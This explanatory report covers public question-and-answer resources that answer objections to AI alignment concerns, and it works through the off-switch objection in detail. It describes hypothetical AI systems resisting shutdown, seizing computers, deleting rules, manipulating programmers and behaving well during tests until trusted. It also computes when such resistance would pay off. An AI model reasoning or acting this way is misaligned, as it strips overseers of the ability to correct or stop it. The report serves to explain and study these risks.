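# Question-and-answer resources for common objections to AI alignment concerns

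## The resources and the objections they answer

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Newcomers who don't yet know the standard arguments tend to raise the same doubts and propose the same simple fixes, often starting with "why not just". Since 2015, several people and groups have tried to answer these objections once and in public. The main results are the explanation website Arbital, Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), Rob Miles's explainer videos, and AISafety.info, an interactive FAQ.

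A typical objection is that a computer can't do any harm because we can just unplug it. Conscious Entities' *The kill switch* (2016), a blog post, opens with a colleague who used to say that if computers "got cheeky, you could just pull the plug out". Officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked much the same question of a guest they had invited to discuss AI. The guest later posted the reply as *Can't we just unplug it?*, hoping other people could use it. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about extinction risk from AI, also has a page on the question, *Can we just pull the plug?*

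A good answer to a one-line question can take a page, so people who have written the same answer several times would like something to link to. On LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place, the host of the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* asked for direct replies where possible, but added that a link to a good explanation is better than no reply, and a short answer with a link is better still. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of a human mind.) The rules of a similar thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, recommend linking to answers by Stampy, the project behind AISafety.info, as a way to help people "with minimal effort". They also point out that anyone who improves a linked answer improves it for everyone who asks later.

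### Terms

AISafety.info's *What is AI safety?* notes that people sometimes use "AI alignment" and "AI safety" interchangeably for the whole set of problems around smarter-than-human AI. The FAQs are usually about superintelligence, meaning a mind much more intelligent than any human.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. It contradicts the common expectation that a very clever machine would notice that its goal was stupid and drop it. Alexander illustrates the thesis with contraception, which people use even though they understand that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce. The thesis concerns only what can exist, not how likely anyone is to build a brilliant machine with a terrible goal.

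Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals favour the same subgoals. Alexander takes three from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro: staying in existence, keeping one's current goal, and gaining power. His example is a program told to calculate as many digits of pi as it can in a year. On its own hardware it would reach one trillion. With a supercomputer two hundred times faster it would reach about two hundred trillion, so trying to take over that supercomputer would yield more digits on average even if the attempt had a one-in-a-hundred chance of success and failure meant no digits. A request for the first hundred digits of pi gives the program much less reason to do this, because the task has an end point. The argument is therefore strongest for open-ended goals.

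Another common term is "corrigible", which describes a system that cooperates with human attempts to correct it, including attempts to switch it off.

### The objections and the standard replies

The recurring objections fall into six types. Five propose safeguards: switching the AI off, containing it, giving it rules, telling it to do what we mean, and testing it while it is weak. The sixth is that it is too early to worry. Alexander answers all six, and his replies fairly represent the standard ones.

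A newcomer who asks why we can't just switch an AI off may be asking whether we could or whether we would. The first question raises the problem of instrumental convergence. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi can't do so while it is off, so it has a reason to prevent the switch from working. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* makes the same argument with the example of a parent who would fight off a killer for their child's sake even if they didn't value their own life. On the second question, If Anyone Builds It points out that the strongest systems run in corporate data centres, and that companies don't like to shut down a source of revenue. Conscious Entities raises the problem of a computer that is running air traffic control when somebody pulls the plug, though the blogger thinks backup systems would help a good deal.

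One proposal is that careful researchers keep the system in a sealed room without internet access. Alexander replies that it would then be "possibly safe but definitely useless". If the researchers ask it for a cancer cure and mass-produce the chemical it names, they give it a way to affect the world outside the room. This argument is weaker than it looks, since people can test a drug before they give it to millions, though perhaps not well enough if its designer is much cleverer than the testers. Alexander also argues that even if twenty responsible teams lock up their systems, a twenty-first may be a little less responsible. That argument doesn't depend on whether a sealed room would work.

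On the standard account, rules fail because they leave the system's underlying goal unchanged. If a system is told to cure cancer without killing anybody, killing the patients would still be the quickest way to end cancer, so the system might delete the rule. If deleting the rule is forbidden, it might build a copy of itself without the rule. If that is forbidden too, loopholes remain, such as whether releasing a deadly virus counts as killing. Tightening the wording can also block the result you wanted. A cure that saves a million people will save at least one future murderer, so a ban on "causing" any death rules out the cure. Arbital calls the general pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. If you forbid one option, a system that is really trying finds the next best one that you didn't think to forbid.

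The next objection is that we could tell the AI to do what we mean. Alexander answers that changing what the programmer wants may be easier than curing cancer, so a superintelligence could satisfy the instruction by manipulating the programmer. To the follow-up question of whether we could tie the system to what we want right now, before any manipulation, he answers "Maybe." He knows of no disastrous flaw in that idea, but he lists three difficulties. The idea may have a subtle flaw that nobody has spotted, nobody knows how to turn it into code, and if it works, whoever gives the orders (his example is the CEO of Google) has an enormous amount of power.

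The answer on testing a weak system first is again a qualified yes. A system that expects to become much more capable later has a reason to behave well until its handlers trust it before trying to seize computers, because they would probably catch and reprogram it if it tried now. A safe system and an unsafe one that is waiting would therefore both behave well in the test. Even without deception, the test doesn't reveal what a system would do with more options, since one with ordinary human abilities, told to cure cancer, has no better option than to do medical research.

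The last type of objection is that it is too early to worry. Alexander's 2016 version was that AIs weren't yet as smart as rats, and he replied that the warning could be short. On one made-up scale of intelligence, machines that improve at a steady rate take fifty years to get from an average human to Einstein. On another, which puts the two close together on the grounds that evolution needed very little to get from one to the other, the same progress takes a year. He also used the AI researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of a worry that is far too early to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Alexander calculated that a hundred colonists who double every twenty years would fill the planet after 464 years, and would pass three-quarters full only six years before that. The correct figures are about 530 years and eight, which still support his point. His reply doesn't show which scale of intelligence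 is right, and he doesn't claim to know.

The replies about switching off, rules, doing what we mean and testing all assume one system pursuing one open-ended goal as hard as it can. A commenter under the *Superintelligence FAQ* argues that the old warnings assumed intelligence would come from pure reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards alone, whereas current systems learn language first. The same commenter thinks the warnings still hold for pure reinforcement learning, and that related problems appear where developers use it in part. Another commenter says that someone has to show that a conflict with such a machine is likely, as well as that we would lose it. AISafety.info concedes in a footnote that some modern language models could be called corrigible, but says the hard part is building a system that is powerful, goal-directed and corrigible at once. The standard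 replies therefore work fairly well against someone who grants that developers will build a system that relentlessly pursues one open-ended goal and thinks the fix is easy, but someone who doubts that developers will build one needs a different answer.

### The four resources

Arbital came first. Alexei Andreev and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, started it in 2015 with the aim of succeeding Wikipedia. Each page explains one concept. Many people contributed, but Yudkowsky alone wrote about 250,000 words, mostly on alignment, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025). The project ended in 2017, and the site slowly deteriorated. In 2025 the LessWrong team moved the public pages to their own wiki with help from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Users can edit the pages there, though the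 team sets a higher bar for changes to the best imported ones, especially those in a single author's voice. Someone who wants to rewrite a page can instead add a "lens", a separate tab that explains the same subject differently. Newcomers may struggle to find answers because the pages are organised by concept rather than by question. For example, the answer to "why not give it rules?" is under "nearest unblocked strategy", a phrase people would search for only if they already knew the answer.

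The *Superintelligence FAQ*, by contrast, is one long page by one person. Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist, adapted it loosely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its 23 numbered questions follow the order of an argument with a sceptic, each one roughly what a doubtful reader would say to the previous answer. In a note at the top of the LessWrong copy, an editor warns that the FAQ is several years out of date but still recommends it as an introduction for laymen.

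Rob Miles explains arguments about AI risk on his YouTube channel. He also founded AISafety.info, whose team planned to use one of his videos to bring his audience to the site.

AISafety.info is the largest of the question-and-answer pages. At its soft launch in October 2023, it had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft, according to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. A funding page from the same year, AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, puts the number at about three hundred. Volunteers and a small group of paid editors, called "distillation fellows", write the answers. Distillation means rewriting existing research or arguments so that more people can understand them. Any reader can click an edit button to open an answer's Google Doc and leave comments and suggestions, and the editors decide what to do with them. For uncommon questions,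 the team built a chatbot, also called Stampy, that searches a collection of alignment literature and summarises what it finds, with citations.

According to its page *What is this site about?*, AISafety.info mainly covers the risk of human extinction from future AI that acts against its designers' intentions, and leaves out present-day harms and deliberate misuse. The team wants to inform people about this risk without advocating a policy, and to reflect "the views of AI safety researchers in general", including the major positions where those researchers disagree. Most of these researchers presumably entered the field because they already found the worry convincing. On its funding page, the team acknowledges that the project could fail if common views in the AI safety community turn out to be wrong and lead readers to bad decisions.

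The site's current size is harder to establish. A March 2026 copy of its front page, in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, gives no count of answers, so this report relies on the 2023 figures. The copy does show a working site with a chatbot, a reader survey and a donation link, run by volunteers and specialists under a charity called Ashgro Inc. An appeal from Stampy's AI Safety Info, *Keep Stampy Alive*, begins "Stampy is about to die" and commits the team to finishing an improved chatbot and a video with Miles. The appeal is undated, so it is hard to tell whether that crisis is over.

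| Resource | Who writes | Who may edit | Unit of content | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital (2015) | Many contributors, above all Yudkowsky | LessWrong users, with a higher bar for the best imported pages | Concept page, sometimes with several lenses | Ended in 2017; public pages on LessWrong since 2025 |
| *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) | Alexander | Alexander; an editor has added notes | Numbered question within one long page | Online, with a warning that it is out of date |
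| Miles's videos | Miles | Not open to viewers | Video | AISafety.info's front page linked to the channel in March 2026 |
| AISafety.info (soft launch 2023) | Volunteers and paid editors | Anyone may suggest changes; the editors decide | Question with its answer, plus chatbot replies | Online in March 2026 and seeking donations; about 300 answers in 2023, no later count |

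## Choosing which questions to answer

People who build these resources can choose questions by guessing what a sceptical reader will doubt next, starting from the concepts that experts think matter, collecting the questions people ask, or interviewing people who disagree with them. Most projects mix these methods, and each tends to miss a different kind of question.

### Guessing the next doubt

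Near the start of the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander's imaginary sceptic asks whether it is too early to worry. Somebody who accepts that machines might pass human level quickly can still ask why a sudden jump would be dangerous, then why a superintelligence would be hostile, and then whether something so clever would notice that it had misunderstood its instructions. After these questions, the sceptic asks whether there are easy ways to eliminate the problems, and Alexander discusses off switches, tests and rules.

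The order matters because the reply about off switches makes little sense to someone who hasn't yet seen why a system might resist. It also helps readers find the step at which they disagree with Alexander. The weakness is that Alexander made up the sceptic himself. One reader asked him to add a question about why clever people disagree about the risk. His sceptic could hardly raise it, because he moves on only when he has an answer to his last question, and this is a doubt about the whole argument. Someone raised the same doubt in a question thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying they could read one article and conclude that we were all going to die, then read another and conclude that we were all fine. They wanted an accessible account of where the two sides start to diverge.

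Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, used the same method in an FAQ on his website. The questions come from someone who thinks we shouldn't worry about "superdangerous" AI, and the answers from someone who is concerned. He suggests that readers retake a poll after the dialogue, which at least gives them a chance to notice if it hasn't addressed their own objection.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, have a large online Q&A to go with their 2025 book. The site, If Anyone Builds It, groups the questions by chapter, so each one belongs to a step in the book's argument, much as Alexander's numbering ties each question to the one before. This is convenient for someone who has just read the chapter, but it doesn't show whether Yudkowsky and Soares picked a question because readers kept asking it or because it was necessary to the argument.

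AISafety.info also tries to anticipate the reader's next doubt, but it offers several candidates at once. When a reader opens an answer, related questions appear below it. Editors choose these questions and list them in the answer's Google Doc. One commenter under *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* complained that some of them seemed random. A team member replied that they shouldn't be, but granted that the connection might not always be obvious.

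Another commenter there, who wasn't an expert on AI, got stuck much earlier. The introduction for newcomers began by claiming that AI systems had become increasingly capable, and this reader asked, "Capable of what? What kind of systems?" An editor who has spent months on arguments about superintelligence probably won't think of those questions. The team member agreed that the section should make more sense without background knowledge and said they could add some text and links.

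### Starting from the concepts

Arbital's writers, who included Yudkowsky, Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, mostly named concepts instead of starting from questions. Many of these concepts are flaws common to a whole family of proposals.

One Arbital entry can answer several questions. Suppose one newcomer wants to forbid an AI to kill, another wants to forbid it to copy itself, and a third wants to forbid it to deceive its programmers. A list of questions needs three entries for these, but Arbital needs only the one on nearest unblocked strategy, because all three bans invite a search for loopholes. The entry on edge instantiation also answers more than one question. Edge instantiation is the suspicion that if a system finds the option that scores highest on a formal goal you wrote, that option will usually be a weird extreme you didn't want. Arbital's writers thought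 each fix would just move the system to another extreme.

Explaining why a proposal fails is more useful than a list of answers for readers who keep having new ideas. Once they understand why a ban on killing fails, they can check their next rule before proposing it. LessWrong's moderators have drafted a similar explanation of common flaws in new users' posts.

Experts choose the concepts that they themselves need, so even when an Arbital page answers an objection, it may be one that no beginner would raise. One page answers the argument that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than an agent that wants them for something else, such as making paperclips. Only readers who already know the orthogonality thesis fairly well would worry about that. Arbital had a feature for readers' questions, but it went unused.

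When the LessWrong team imported the site in 2025, they picked about twenty pages for readers who would never work through the whole collection. They chose the pages that seemed to them the most engaging and valuable, and ordered them by their own taste and feedback from paid test readers. The result has two tiers. Nearest unblocked strategy is in the first, and edge instantiation is in the second, which holds pages that the team rates highly but considers less accessible or of less general interest. Experts chose the original pages and also made this selection, partly with newcomers in mind, but neither group started from a list of questions that newcomers ask.

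### Collecting what people ask

AISafety.info began with such a list. Its Stampy bot passed comments on Miles's YouTube videos to a Discord server (a group chat), where volunteers could see them. This brought in questions from viewers who had typed the first thing that occurred to them, so the questions were close to what a real newcomer would ask.

From 2022 the team also ran roughly monthly open question threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. These were still going in July 2023, when *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [July 2023]* (2023) appeared. To make asking easy, the organisers didn't expect people to have previous knowledge or search for an answer first. People could even ask questions they already knew the answer to, to see how others would respond. On the Effective Altruism Forum, they could also submit questions anonymously through a form.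 In return, the project could reuse whatever people posted. The organisers suggested that people write slightly fuller replies than the question required, so that the text would also cover similar questions when it went on the site.

The project also had several smaller sources of questions. Readers of *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations 2*, a monthly round-up of new answers, could say what they wanted answered next. At the soft launch, the team asked experts to suggest questions in their own fields. Someone from the project asked another FAQ's writer for permission to take over its questions and answers, perhaps with changes.

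The fullest account of what happens to a question after that is AISafety.info's guide for its write-a-thon, a writing event in June 2023. Together with the project's other documents from that year, it gives roughly this path:

1. Somebody asks. On the site, they type a question into the search box, and if none of the live answers fits, they click "I'm asking something else".
2. The site then shows any unpublished drafts on the subject, each with an edit button. This catches some duplicates.
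3. The question sits in a list on Coda, an online database, with a status such as "Not started", "Bulletpoint sketch" or "In progress". It gets a Google Doc of its own.
4. A writer picks it and claims the document.
5. The writer drafts an answer, usually a few paragraphs with links, and calls for comments on Discord by tagging people who have volunteered to give feedback.
6. After a lot of feedback, a writer who is highly confident in the answer tags the reviewers, whose approval is the usual route to publication.

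None of these steps uses votes or frequency. Members of the project could give each other "stamps" for helpful comments, and the organisers used the totals (with an algorithm called EigenKarma) as one measure of who deserved a paid fellowship, but nobody ranked the questions this way. The forum threads have ordinary upvotes, which could serve as a rough measure of interest, but the guide doesn't direct writers to them.

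The important choice is therefore which question a writer picks. The organisers offered a short list of suggestions but also encouraged people to write on any subject they knew well, and *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* offered its main prizes for the best entries, whatever the question. Participants could also add a new question after checking on Discord that it suited the site. The guide's example of something to search for is Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing agents that hardly any newcomer will have heard of. Under these rules, a dull question that thousands of people ask can stay at "Not started" while someone writes a careful answer on a subject they love. Another event, *Join Stampy's AISafety.info Writing & Editing Hackathon*, ran over four days in late August.

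One earlier group might have corrected for this, since newcomers know better than any editor what is confusing. According to *Student project for engaging with AI alignment*, four students in Norway, all very new to AI, worked on the project's wiki for three hours a week over six weeks. The project description let participants write questions as well as answers, but the group worked only on answers.

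A popular question can also lack a good answer because the people who could write one are busy or think it unwise. In one of the Effective Altruism Forum threads, someone remarked how little the people most worried about AI said about how exactly it would destroy the world. One person replied that they had meant to write such a scenario two years earlier but never finished it. Another had thought of some possibilities but wouldn't share them, because they might help somebody carry them out. A third person asked how to improve an answer on the subject, "since this is a question a lot of people ask".

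AISafety.info said on its funding page that its human-written answers covered the most common questions. That may be right, but without a count it rests on the team's impression. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot generates a reply only when the site has no human-written answer to give. The editors could tally the questions that get generated replies to see what people ask that the site doesn't yet answer.

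### Sixteen questions from one thread

Sixteen questions from *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [~monthly thread]*, an early LessWrong thread in the series, illustrate what people ask in an open thread. They fall into four rough groups.

| Group | Questions | Examples | Close counterpart in the *Superintelligence FAQ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of research | 8 | Why does decision theory matter for alignment? Why is counterfactual reasoning a concern? | 0 |
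| Priorities | 3 | Why not slow down technology in general? Could alignment research do more harm than good? | 0 |
| The field and the people in it | 3 | How do researchers who expect doom find joy? Why did a course change its reading list? | 0 |
| What safe AI would look like | 2 | What would it look like to solve alignment? Why wouldn't a tool or an oracle be safe? | 2 |

Of the sixteen questions, only the one about tools and oracles resembles the standard "why not just" proposals. A tool AI would do a job without pursuing goals of its own, and an oracle would only answer questions. Alexander discusses much the same idea with his sealed room. None of the sixteen is about off switches, although AISafety.info has an entry on them, *Why can't we just turn the AI off if it starts to misbehave?* Half of the sixteen require a fair amount of prior reading to ask.

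This is odd if newcomers keep making the same few proposals, as many people on LessWrong seem to believe. The slides for *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023) quote someone who offered $5,000 for a chatbot that would hurry everyone through "the bad alignment bingo", meaning the usual mistakes. These sixteen questions include only about one of them. Perhaps people who think they have found a simple fix post it as a proposal instead of going to a thread for questions. The thread also seems to have attracted regulars. One person wanted the quickest way to learn about AI policy, and mentioned having asked the same thing the month before. They had asked it in an earlier thread, *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, and called it "definitely a dumb question".

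A smaller thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, with eleven comments, is similar. People asked about wild animals, the history of the term "AI alignment" and whether to take a course in reinforcement learning. One person did raise a classic objection in another form, asking whether an AGI is likely to reason its way to the one true morality, if there is one.

Sixteen questions are far too few to show what most newcomers ask. They aren't a random sample of the thread's 108 comments, and someone else might well group them differently. They also come from people who felt comfortable enough on LessWrong to comment there.

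AISafety.info's coverage is harder to quantify, but the replies that Olivier Coutu, who worked on its answers, left under other people's posts give some idea of it. In three of them he pointed askers to four existing entries, including one on whether we are still missing key insights for AGI and one on scaling laws (the regular way in which AI models improve with more data and computing power). He also mentioned a gap twice. One asker's question had no entry yet, so he offered a related one as a start. Another asker was interested in what an aligned superintelligence might do, and he said the team was still working on answers about that. With a few hundred answers, the site could often offer a related entry, but not always one that exactly matched the question.

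A thread brings out follow-up questions better than a finished FAQ does. The person who asked why a tool or an oracle wouldn't be safe soon edited the question to say that people could obviously use an oracle to do harm, and that they should have asked why it would be a catastrophic risk to mankind. One person replied that if you ask an oracle which code to run to achieve some goal, it will very probably give you the code for an agent. Someone then asked why it wouldn't give you ordinary software. Another reply raised the possibility of an oracle with a hidden agenda, and someone asked why anyone would expect it to have one. A good entry on oracles would have to answer those two follow-ups, and an author who had only the original question might not think of either.

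### Asking the people who disagree

People who think concerns about AI alignment are overblown have little reason to visit a thread for beginners, so anyone who wants to hear their objections has to seek them out. Vael Gates interviewed AI researchers, and those interviews led to a website of objections.

Researchers' objections can differ considerably from a newcomer's. In one Effective Altruism Forum thread, somebody passed on the doubts of a couple of professors and a PhD candidate in AI about the argument that a system might behave well in training and seek power once it is in use. They said the system would have to notice that training was over, which seemed to require some kind of memory that current methods make very difficult. The reply was that it needn't remember anything, because a model can learn what its training looks like and recognise when something is different. For example,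 if it is emailing a company's employees on behalf of the chief executive and they answer as real employees would, it can be fairly sure that this isn't a test.

The professors' question is an objection to one of the standard replies. Alexander's answer on testing a weak system assumes that the system can tell when it is safe to misbehave. A newcomer who asks "why not test it first?" may accept that, but someone who trains models for a living asks how the system would know. An FAQ built from beginners' questions leaves that follow-up unanswered.

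For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Lukas Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 effective altruists (people in a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) who were sceptical about existential risk from AGI or thought that the movement overrated it. He wrote up their arguments as a reference for anyone who wants to explain AI safety better. The interviewees had almost certainly met the standard case already, so their doubts help show what the usual answers fail to settle.

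Readers of his post wanted to know how much weight each argument carried. One asked which arguments were the most common and which were people's cruxes, the points that would change their minds if proved wrong. The same reader asked which arguments appeal only to people who have read little about AI safety, since some reading might resolve those without anyone writing new answers. These are good questions for anyone choosing entries, but 22 interviews are too few to answer them with much confidence. Interviews are better for finding objections an author hadn't thought of.

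It takes less work to collect objections that critics have already published, but those critics may not share the doubts that most people have. PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* uses this method with an article by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy on scepticism about AI risk, and refers readers to AISafety.info for other common objections. The arrangement of the replies also matters, because somebody with a doubt usually doesn't know which critic shares it. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, kept a list of replies on his website sorted by critic, and in 2016 a reader told him that sorting it by argument would be more helpful.

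Measuring how common each objection is requires a survey. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and why. They then sorted the comments of those who disagreed into recurring themes. This comes closest to a count of objections among people who would never post on LessWrong. But Rethink Priorities point out that some of the answers may be reactions to the statement's wording. For example, someone who agrees that AI could be dangerous might still reject the statement because they think nuclear war is a much more urgent problem.

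## Writing an answer: the off-switch objection as an example

In the 1978 pilot of *Battlestar Galactica*, a boy who has just heard about a race of hostile machines asks, "If they're machines, why don't we just turn 'em off?" Someone quoted the scene in *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, and admitted to having the same question as an adult. Their toaster had no AI, and they could just unplug it. They hadn't thought before that a machine might know about its off switch and might not want anyone to use it.

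An answer for this person has to explain why a machine would care about being switched off, how it could prevent that, and why its designers couldn't simply build it not to care. Alexander, Miles, Arbital and AISafety.info all give much the same motive, which is that a machine can't finish its task while it is off. They differ much more on the machine's abilities and the designers' options.

### Four versions of the argument

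Alexander spreads the argument over two questions of the *Superintelligence FAQ*. Question 4.1, which he answers in about 540 words, is whether a superintelligence would be too clever to misunderstand a command. He replies that it would know what people meant but would still pursue the literal command. He then gives the example of a program that calculates pi, which would gain by taking over a supercomputer, then every computer in the world, and finally human civilisation, so that people could build it more computers.

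In question 5.1, which is about 280 words long, Alexander considers whether people could turn the program off once they noticed. He answers "No", because the program would lose the two hundred trillion digits it expects from its plan. Near the end he adds an important limit: a safely contained system can't do much to resist. The explanation of why containment is hard is back in Part 3. Someone who follows a link straight to 5.1 learns why the program would resist but has to take it on trust that it could, and may wonder where the two hundred trillion digits came from.

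AISafety.info's entry is about as long as 5.1 (roughly 275 words, plus another hundred in footnotes), but it doesn't depend on any other entry. It begins by saying that people also have "off switches" and defend them, and uses the example of a parent protecting a child to show that this needn't come from a fear of death. It adds that a capable enough AI would succeed in resisting shutdown. It then defines corrigibility and admits that it isn't clear how to build this into a goal-directed system, even in simple cases.

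The parent example makes the same point as the digits of pi example without using numbers, but a sceptic can reply that parents evolved to protect their children and that nobody has to build a machine like that. Whether a machine could avoid shutdown gets very little space. A footnote lists some ways it might, such as escaping through the internet, copying itself and hiding its intentions.

Miles (2017), in *AI "stop button" problem*, a video for the YouTube channel Computerphile, uses a robot instead. Summify's *AI "Stop Button" Problem* is a machine-made summary of the video and may have some details wrong, but it agrees on the main example with viewers' comments under Boing Boing's *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*. According to the summary, Miles goes through the obvious fixes in turn:

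1. The robot's task is to fetch a cup of tea, and there is a baby in its path. You reach for the stop button. The robot gets no reward if you press it, so it fights you off.
2. You make a pressed button worth as much as the tea. Now the robot presses the button itself, because that is quicker. If you make the button worth less than the tea, the robot goes back to fighting you.
3. You put the button where the robot can't reach it. The robot then has to work on you, by lying or manipulation. If it wants to stay on, it may be very careful around the baby for as long as you are testing it.
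4. You keep the button secret. A machine with general intelligence will learn enough about people to guess that they would want a button, and it may hide the fact that it has guessed.

This version is strong because Miles raises the viewer's next idea and answers it. One viewer on Boing Boing still objected that a robot would prefer the quicker option only if someone had added a preference for speed. That isn't quite right. If the tea and the button are each worth 10 points and the robot has a 95% chance of making the tea, trying to make it is worth 9.5 points on average, so the robot would rather press the button even if it doesn't care about time.

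The same viewer proposed making the tea worthless as soon as anyone tries to press the button. Somebody replied that the robot would then immediately try to press it. The fix does fail, but probably for a different reason. Suppose the tea is worth 10 points and a button press is worth 5. Once you reach for the button, the tea is worth nothing, so the robot will let you press it. Until then, the robot would lose 5 points if you reached for the button, so it has a reason to stop you from reaching.

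Arbital's *Corrigibility* is the longest written version, at more than 1,500 words, and the most exact. It first defines a corrigible agent as one that has no reason to interfere when its operators modify it or stop it. Such an agent doesn't deceive or manipulate them, or hide its thinking from them, and it makes sure that any further systems it builds are corrigible too. The article then explains why an agent might have a motive to resist modification. If you alter a stamp-collecting agent so that it wants bottle caps, there will be fewer stamps. The agent judges this by its present preferences, which are about stamps, so it opposes the change.

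The Arbital page covers reprogramming as well as switching off, but it is difficult for beginners. Readers need to know that a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them, and it helps to have read several other Arbital pages. The page is also unfinished, and its "Utility indifference" section still contains a reminder to explain the term.

| Version | Length | Main premises | What readers must already know |
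|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence FAQ*, 4.1 and 5.1 | About 820 words | One open-ended goal; more computing power gives more digits; the system can escape containment | Parts 2 and 3 of the FAQ, for the supercomputer and for containment |
| AISafety.info | About 275 words, plus 100 in footnotes | The system pursues goals; shutdown would stop it from reaching them; it is capable enough to resist | The words "agentic", "instrumental" and "intrinsically" |
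| Miles | 20 minutes | The robot seeks the highest reward; it can predict what people will do | Very little |
| Arbital | More than 1,500 words | The agent judges any change by its present preferences | Utility functions and several other Arbital pages |

### Working the FAQ's numbers

The pi example is the only one of the four with figures, so readers can check how much the conclusion depends on them. Suppose the program can either calculate one trillion digits in a year on its own computer or spend the first month trying to seize a computer 200 times as fast. If it succeeds, it has eleven months left and calculates 200 × 11/12, or about 183 trillion digits. (Alexander's figure of 200 trillion ignores the lost month.) If it fails, assume its operators shut it down and it calculates none.

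If the chance of success is *p*, trying yields 183*p* trillion digits on average, compared with a guaranteed one trillion for not trying. Trying therefore yields more on average once *p* exceeds 1/183, or about 0.55%. Alexander himself claims only that a small chance of failure wouldn't deter the program.

This result depends on the assumptions that the task has no end point, that two trillion digits are exactly twice as good as one trillion, and that the program loses only digits if its operators catch it. The table changes one assumption at a time.

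| Assumption changed | Trying pays if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55% |
| Failure costs only the lost month, and the program then carries on | 0.05% |
| The attempt takes six months | 1% |
| The other computer is only twice as fast | 55% |
| Value grows with the square root of the number of digits | 7% |
| Each tenfold increase in digits adds the same value | 84% |
| Getting caught is as bad as losing 100 trillion digits | 36% |
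| Digits beyond the first trillion are worth nothing | Never pays |
| The task is to find the first hundred digits | Never pays |

The threshold can be anywhere from 0.05% to 84%, or the attempt may never be worthwhile. This depends heavily on how the program values extra digits. If each tenfold increase in digits adds the same value, one trillion digits score 12 and 183 trillion score about 14.3, so the program would be risking 12 to gain about 2.3.

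A high threshold may stop deterring a system as it becomes more capable. A weak program might have a 5% chance of seizing the supercomputer, and several of these changes would deter it. A superintelligence might have a 95% chance, and then only the changes in the last two rows would. So a designer who expects the system to become very capable needs to give it a goal that leaves it nothing to gain from seizing the supercomputer.

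The row about getting caught also leaves open where the extra penalty would come from. A program whose only goal is to produce digits can't do worse than zero digits, so its operators can't threaten it with anything worse. The designers would have to write the penalty into its goal. Arbital predicts that penalties like this will generally fail in the same way, through the nearest unblocked strategy. Here the program might look for a way to use the supercomputer that didn't count as seizing it.

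The task with an end point is safer, but people sometimes object that the program would seek more computers to make sure its hundred digits were right. At its ordinary speed, it finds the digits in about three thousandths of a second and can spend the rest of the year checking them. Suppose that after checking, there is a 99.9% chance that the digits are right, that seizing the supercomputer would make this certain, and that a failed attempt would still lose everything. The attempt would then be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 99.9%. If the program could hand over its digits first and had nothing to lose by trying, the attempt might be worthwhile even for such a small gain.

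### The switch itself

Whether the program would resist the off switch is a separate calculation from whether it would seize a computer, and in the situation Alexander describes the answer is much more robust. The program has spent its time on a takeover, it has no digits yet, and someone is about to turn it off. It gets zero digits if it allows the shutdown, so resisting with any chance of success gives it a higher expected number. The speed of the other computer doesn't matter, and neither does the way the program values extra digits. Even a program whose goal was only a hundred digits would resist if it hadn't found them yet.

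The program's incentives are different when nobody is trying to turn it off. Suppose it is calculating on its own computer and thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will turn it off before it gets anywhere. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects to calculate 0.9 trillion digits. If its operators would shut it down for a failed attempt to disable the switch, it needs a better than 90% chance of success to expect more digits from trying. A program that might fail has good reason to leave the switch alone, at least for now. This fits Alexander's reply about testing, in which a weak AI waits until its handlers trust it.

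Another viewer on Boing Boing thought that Miles had overlooked long-term thinking. If the robot wants to do as much as possible of what you want, the viewer reasoned, it shouldn't care about a button that only puts it to sleep. This is a fair point about a pause. If the pi program stops for one week out of 52 and then resumes, it loses about 2% of its digits. Resisting would be worthwhile only if it had a better than 98% chance of success, assuming that failure meant a permanent shutdown. But people usually stop a misbehaving machine to change it. If they are going to give it a different goal, it will calculate no more digits after the pause, so it has the same reason to resist as before.

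### Building a machine that doesn't mind

The person with the toaster then asked why designers couldn't add a rule that the AI must let any human press the stop button at any time. Someone replied that a passer-by who presses the button while a robot paramedic is resuscitating a patient may kill the patient. This is a reasonable worry about who should have access to the button, but it doesn't explain why the rule would be hard to build.

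*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the difficulty plainly. Designers want the AI to follow an "on-goal" until someone presses the button and an "off-goal" afterwards, without giving it a reason to manipulate the button in either direction. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes much the same problem using two utility functions, *U_X* and *U_Y*, and a switch *S* between them. The AI should want to keep the switch working, but it should not want to prevent anyone from pressing it or cause anyone to press it. Nayebi (2026) formally lists similar conditions. Miles's robot breaks one of these conditions when the tea is worth more than the button and another when the button is worth more.

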